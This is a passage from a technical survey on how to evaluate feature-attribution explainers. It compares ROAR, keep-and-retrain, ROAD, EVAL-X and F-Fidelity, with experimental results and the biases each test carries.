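A more independent judge would still learn from the target's outputs, since the question is about the target. But it would have a different architecture and starting weights, and its training images would not have been used to train the surrogate. Its masks would include connected holes as well as scattered blocks, and would cover all amounts of removal. One could also check the judge against separate models, each trained for one fixed mask, such as a mask that always hides the left half of the image. Jethani and colleagues did this check for all 2,048 subsets of their artificial data. If the explainers' ranking stayed the same under two such judges, shared errors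 would be unlikely to explain it.

### One explainer under four judges

Covert and colleagues partly did this with ViT Shapley, the FastSHAP-type explainer for vision transformers. They measured accuracy on ImageNette as they removed or added the top-ranked patches, using four different judges.

| Judge | Removing the top patches | Adding the top patches |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned surrogate | Best | Best |
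| A separate evaluation model | Best | Best |
| Retraining as in ROAR | Several methods did better | Best |
| Retraining without patch positions | Best when few patches were missing | Best |

The surrogate provides the least independent test, because ViT Shapley was trained using that model. ViT Shapley's lead under the separate evaluation model is stronger evidence, because that model was trained directly on masked images and had no connection to the original classifier. The lead is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks of the surrogate, although two vision transformers may share some errors.

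Retraining reversed the deletion result. When Covert and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and trained new classifiers on the remaining ones, several other attribution methods lowered accuracy more than ViT Shapley did. They think the patches ViT Shapley removed left a hole that revealed the object's shape and position, which the new classifier could use to recognise it. To test this, they retrained without positional embeddings, which encode each patch's position for a vision transformer. The new classifier then had no information about the hole's outline, and ViT Shapley again lowered accuracy fastest, at least while few patches were missing. They found the same pattern with a smaller transformer.

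## How retraining tests can mislead

The retrained classifiers whose results counted against ViT Shapley had probably learned to use the shape of the deleted region, which the target model had not used in its predictions. A retrained network uses whatever predicts the label in its new data. Its accuracy therefore shows how much information about the label remained after deletion, but not which information the target model had used. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR measures the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model, because it scores a series of new models.

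ROAR can penalise a correct attribution when features are redundant. Suppose a table has one column for monthly income and another for yearly income, and the target model uses only the monthly column. A correct attribution ranks that column first and gives the yearly one no credit. After ROAR deletes the monthly column, the new model learns from the yearly one and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks useless. An attribution that wrongly splits the credit between the columns scores better, because deleting its top two features removes both. Conditional removal produces this split, so ROAR should score FastSHAP with a surrogate above FastSHAP with marginal removal here, even when the goal is to find out which column the model uses.

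According to *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), a good ROAR result therefore shows that an attribution is faithful to some degree, but a bad result does not settle whether it is faithful. The paper's remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks some of the words, trains a new model, and computes new attributions for that model before masking more. In the income example, the second round of attributions would point to the yearly column. The method accounts for every redundancy only if each round masks a single word, which would require training far too many models. It also suits amortized explainers poorly, since each new model would need a newly trained explainer. From the second round on, the attributions no longer describe the original model.

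### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, changed attribution maps in a way that cannot add information about the model, and checked whether the ROAR score improved. They blurred each finished map without using the photograph, the label or the classifier. If two classifiers produce different maps for the same photograph, blurring may make the maps more alike, but it can't reveal a difference that wasn't there before. In symbols, let $X$ be the photograph, $A$ its map, $\tilde A$ the blurred map and $Z$ the classifier and attribution method behind it. Then

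$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. This is a case of the data processing inequality.

Song and colleagues tested nine kinds of map, including baselines, on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small images), SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (bird photographs). They removed the top 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels, which gives 81 comparisons. Applying a slight Gaussian blur to the maps lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them. Max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved the score in 74. On ROAD, a later test described below, the counts were 78 and 76. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. The effect was clearest on CUB-200.

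A comparison of two random rankings on the same bird photographs suggests why. One deletes scattered pixels and the other deletes a single rectangle. The table shows percentage accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither ranking uses any information about the classifier. When scattered pixels are deleted, their neighbours still show most of the bird, but a large rectangle can hide all of it. Without retraining, however, Wang and Wang found that many small holes lowered the prediction faster than a few large ones. Retraining seems to replace a bias towards scattered deletions with one towards connected deletions.

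Smoother maps also scored better among those that Song and colleagues had not blurred. They measured roughness by total variation, the quantity that mask predictors penalise, and fitted a straight line between it and the retrained accuracy. The line explained between 82% and 95% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Blurring had an inconclusive effect on scores only for Grad-CAM, whose maps start at a low resolution and so change little when blurred further.

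### A counterexample with two features

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label equal $x_1$. An attribution gives a score of 2 to the feature it marks as important and 1 to the other, and each feature is equally likely to be marked. ROAR then sets the top-ranked feature to zero and trains a new model.

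If the attribution selects $x_1$, only $x_2$ remains, and the new model can do no better than guess. If it selects $x_2$, the new model still has $x_1$ and is always right. The average accuracy is 75%.

Suppose we replace the first score with the sum of the two, which is always 3, and the second with slightly less than 3. The new scores are the same for every attribution, so they contain no information about which feature was important. But ROAR now always deletes $x_1$, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score.

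The trick works because the informative feature happens to come first. A rule that always put $x_2$ first would have raised accuracy to 100%. Similarly, ranking the centre of every photograph highest would score well in datasets where objects tend to be in the middle. The example also shows that ROAR can penalise a faithful explanation of a bad model. If a model relies on $x_2$, the correct attribution gets the worst possible score.

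The blurring experiments are less conclusive than this proof because blurring can improve an attribution without adding information. If neighbouring pixels matter about equally to the classifier, smoothing a noisy gradient map may bring its ranking closer to the correct one, and its better ROAR score would then be justified. This objection doesn't apply to the random rectangle, which contained no information about the classifier. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation next to ROAR scores, rather than abandoning ROAR.

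### What this means for trained explainers

Song and colleagues didn't test any trained explainers, so what follows is inference. Mask predictors are usually trained with a smoothness penalty, and many also enlarge a coarse mask to the size of the image. FastSHAP and CXPlain score whole blocks of an image. All of them should get better ROAR scores than gradient methods that rank single pixels, even when they are no more faithful.

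The bias could also have contributed to the result of Phang and colleagues, whose mask network did better under ROAR when they trained it against a changing pool of classifiers. Żołna and colleagues found that such a pool made their masks much smoother. If it also smoothed Phang and colleagues' masks, some of the advantage came from the masks' shape.

One control would be to average every map over the same blocks before ranking them. Another would be to use a harder baseline, such as removing a random rectangle instead of random pixels. If an attribution lowers accuracy on CUB-200 to 40% with half the image removed, it beats random pixels by 31 points but does worse than a random rectangle.

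### Negative scores

Cai and colleagues found a different problem with ROAR. It removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores stay until the end. These features count against the class, but they can be very informative.

In their handwritten digits, for example, the downstroke of a 7 also looks like a 1, so an attribution for "7" may give it a negative score. In an image of a 1, the same stroke is the main evidence and gets a high score. ROAR therefore deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. Before the deletion, a network couldn't tell a 1 from a 7 by this stroke alone. Afterwards the stroke appears only in 7s, so a retrained network can use it to recognise them. Cai and colleagues prove that evidence shared between classes becomes more informative in this way.

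A correct attribution can give negative scores to pixels on the object. Suppose a classifier's raw outputs for "dog" and "cat" are both 0 without a patch of fur, and 1 and 2 with it. The fur raises the raw output for "dog", but it lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.27 once softmax turns the raw outputs into probabilities, so its attribution for that probability should be negative.

Cai and colleagues propose several remedies. They rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so that strongly negative features are also removed early, though redundant features can still distort this version. They also propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, which tests whether the attribution found features that matter rather than whether it found all of them. To reduce computation, they replace retraining with fine-tuning either the whole target model or only its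 last layer, the classification head.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Cai and colleagues report with 90% of the pixels removed. They used a different network for each dataset. STL-10 is another collection of small photographs. Lower accuracy is better in the "remove" rows and higher in the "keep" rows.

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
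| Digits | Remove, retrain | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits | Keep, retrain | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Digits | Keep, fine-tune head | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Remove, retrain | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep, retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep, fine-tune head | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL-10 | Remove, retrain | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
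| STL-10 | Keep, retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10 | Keep, fine-tune head | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

In the ordinary ROAR test, which removes the top-ranked pixels, all three methods do worse than random on every dataset. When the test keeps those pixels instead, all three do at least slightly better than random. Integrated Gradients comes first, although its lead on CIFAR-10 after full retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed the keeping test because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones. Squaring removes the sign, so ROAR separated the squared maps from the rest partly because of the sign problem.

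The two retraining tests are more informative together than either is alone. With SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, the pixels with the highest scores gave an accuracy of 83.5%, and those with the lowest gave 84.2%, so the sign of its scores is evidently a poor guide to which pixels support the prediction. Cai and colleagues suggest that a good attribution should give higher accuracy with the highest-scoring pixels than with the lowest-scoring ones, and only Integrated Gradients does so on all three datasets.

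The evidence that the new tests are right is weaker. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds and took its win as support for their tests. When it did little better than random on SwinT, an ImageNet transformer, they blamed the attribution rather than the tests. Their reasons are plausible. For the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point $(1,1)$, for example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives both features a score of zero, because their effects cancel at every step. But without knowing the correct attribution, we can't tell whether the attribution or the test failed.

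### What fine-tuning only the last layer leaves out

Fine-tuning only the head takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining, but the exact saving depends on how long the original network trained. The digit network trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and the STL-10 network for 300. Fine-tuning the head always took 10 epochs on a tenth of the data, so it processed about 30 times fewer images for the digits and 300 times fewer for STL-10. The test also needs fewer attributions, with the number for ImageNet falling from about 1.33 million to 180,000.

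Fine-tuning only the head leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so the test stays closer to the target model and can't reorganise the network around features that the target ignored. But those layers still receive masked images that they never learned to process. With a random 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, Cai and colleagues got 13.0% accuracy by fine-tuning only the head, while Hooker and colleagues got 63.5% by retraining the whole network. The two studies differ in their details, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Most of the network's difficulty with masked images apparently remains, so this kind of test shares some of the weaknesses of deletion scores on an unchanged model.

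### Which trained explainers have this problem

Cai and colleagues tested gradient methods, but the same reasoning should apply to trained explainers. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley produce signed scores, so evidence against a class is ranked last and removed last. ROAR should therefore underrate both methods, and ranking by the absolute value of the scores should help.

Mask predictors output values between 0 and 1, and CXPlain's softmax makes all its scores positive. Neither method ranks evidence against a class below irrelevant background, so the distortion should be milder, though it may not disappear. A mask for "7" will probably leave out the stroke that looks like a 1, and CXPlain's training gives such a stroke little or no credit if removing it lowers the loss. The stroke then ranks with the irrelevant pixels and may be left in the image with them. Ranking scores by size can't fix this,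 because the scores don't show that the stroke mattered.

### The shape of the mask

A mask's shape alone can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the masks from gradient-based attributions for CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. In ROAR, this leak makes a good attribution look bad, because the retrained model can predict the class from the shape of the removed region. In a test that keeps the top-ranked features, the leak should instead reward explainers that encode the class in their selection, as L2X did.

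### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is designed to hide which pixels are missing. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 100, 100, 120 and 120 and the diagonal ones 90, 110, 110 and 130, the pixel becomes 440/6 + 440/12 = 110. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves for them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to spot the exact averages.

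A small network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was constant, but did much worse with the averages. Images filled with the averages also look more natural, so Rong and colleagues skip the retraining and run the test on the original classifier, which is the model being explained.

The main tests of ROAD used CIFAR-10 and eight gradient-based attribution methods. A reliable test should rank the methods in much the same order whether it removes the most important or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. For instance, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients looked like the best of four related methods in one ranking and the worst in the other. When removed pixels were instead filled with weighted averages of neighboring pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining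 and 0.58 without it.

Retraining also mattered much less with the new fill. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

This is good evidence that ROAD is consistent, but consistent tests can share a bias. Blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, so hiding the mask did not remove the preference for smooth maps. The fill may even strengthen it, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that averaging almost restores an isolated pixel, but not the middle of a large hole. An explainer that marks scattered pixels would then score poorly even if the classifier relies on them. ROAD may also be less consistent in other settings.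 *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that ROAD does no better than simple baselines across more varied models and datasets.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the masks small and train the model to cope with them. Their test has two parts.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the target on inputs with up to 10% of the features masked at random. As in EVAL-X, the masks don't depend on any explainer, so one copy serves for all of them.
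2. Take the top-ranked features of an attribution, remove a random half of them, and record how much the copy's accuracy falls. Never remove more than 10% of the whole input. Repeat this 50 times and average the results, then do the same for the features outside the top-ranked set.

If the top-ranked set covers half of an image, removing half of it would delete 25% of the pixels, but the limit reduces this to 10%. The masked inputs therefore never have larger gaps than the inputs used in fine-tuning. EVAL-X, which trains with about half of the features hidden, lacks this guarantee.

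Zheng and colleagues checked the test on attribution maps whose correct ranking was known. They took maps from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. More noise makes a map worse, so a good test should rank the six versions from least noise to most. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's order and the correct one when the tests remove top-ranked features. The signs are reversed from the original so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the fully reversed order. "Partial removal" removes random parts of the top-ranked set but doesn't fine-tune the model.

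| Dataset and maps | Unchanged model | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with pure noise near the top. F-Fidelity does best or ties for best in every row, but with a score of 0.26 it is hardly reliable for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Much of the improvement comes from removing only random parts of the top-ranked set, and fine-tuning helps most where partial removal alone fails. When the features outside the top-ranked set were removed instead, all four tests ranked these image maps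 perfectly.

The Grad-CAM results complicate the finding that ROAR prefers smooth maps. Adding noise to a Grad-CAM map makes it rougher, yet it improved the ROAR score. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the masks leak information or that something went wrong in the retraining. A leak would explain the result if the connected hole left by a smooth mask reveals the object's outline. A smooth mask could then score better or worse under ROAR depending on whether it hides the object or reveals its shape.

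F-Fidelity also has weaknesses that the noise test can't show. The fine-tuned copy differs slightly from the original model. Larger training masks help it handle missing pixels but make it agree less often with the original's predictions. The 10% limit makes redundancy harder to detect, since a small random gap in the picture of a seal leaves most of its face visible. The noise test only measures whether a metric can distinguish a map from a damaged copy of itself. Noise would also degrade a map that outlines the main object regardless of the classifier, so a metric could pass this test and still rank such outlines above faithful maps.

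On text, the simple test with an unchanged model recovered the order almost perfectly, so Zheng and colleagues recommend F-Fidelity mainly for models that react strongly to small gaps. Masking 10% of the input at random can show whether a model does. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0%. A text classifier fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%. This advice may be too relaxed for explainers that choose their own masks. Hase and colleagues searched for and found word sets that exploited ordinary language models, and such sets are much harder to withstand than random gaps or added noise.

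Evaluating two explainers on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Each further explainer adds about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity and 3,700 to ROAR, so evaluating ten explainers would take roughly 2.3 hours with F-Fidelity and 10 hours with ROAR.

The score can also indicate how large an explanation should be. In theory, it rises until the top-ranked set covers the most influential group of features, and falls once the set grows well beyond that group. On coloured images of digits, the curve had a flat stretch that began or ended at the digit's actual size. This could help researchers set the area penalty of a mask predictor, which they now choose largely by trial and error.

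### What each test measures

Evaluation models trained on random masks share a weakness with retraining tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that are built from words typical of the predicted label and use nothing else from the model being explained. With only ten words per review, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7%. Unlike L2X's single pixel, these words contain real evidence about the label, so EVAL-X correctly measures what it is meant to measure. But Jethani and colleagues designed it to detect explainers that encode the prediction in their selection, and it can't detect one that has learned to select features typical of each class regardless of how the model uses them.

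The table compares the tests. The last column is partly inference, since most of the studies behind it did not include trained explainers.

| Test | Question it answers | Cost | Known bias | Explainers it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on the unchanged target | How does the target react to this fill? | Runs of the target only | Unfamiliar inputs, many small holes | Mask predictors and others trained with the same fill |
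| ROAR | How much information about the label is left? | One training per explainer and removal level, with repeats | Redundancy, negative scores, connected holes, mask shape | Smooth masks over all usable evidence, unless their shape reveals the class |
| Keep and retrain | Do the top-ranked features predict the label? | Same as ROAR | Mask shape | Explainers that encode the class or outline objects |
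| Keep and fine-tune the head | Can the target's hidden layers still use the top-ranked features? | About a hundredth of retraining | Hidden layers still see unfamiliar inputs | Explainers that use the same fill |
| Evaluation model (EVAL-X) | Do the visible features predict the label, or the target's output? | One training for all explainers | Training masks differ from test masks, label-typical features | FastSHAP with a similar surrogate, explainers that select typical features |
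| ROAD | Does the target lose accuracy when interpolation fills the gaps? | Under 1% of ROAR | Smooth maps, isolated pixels reappear | Smooth mask predictors, explainers that score large blocks |
| F-Fidelity | Does a copy trained on small gaps depend on the top-ranked features? | One fine-tuning for all explainers, plus repeated runs | Copy differs from the target, small gaps miss redundant evidence | Unclear, possibly regression explainers trained on similar random masks |
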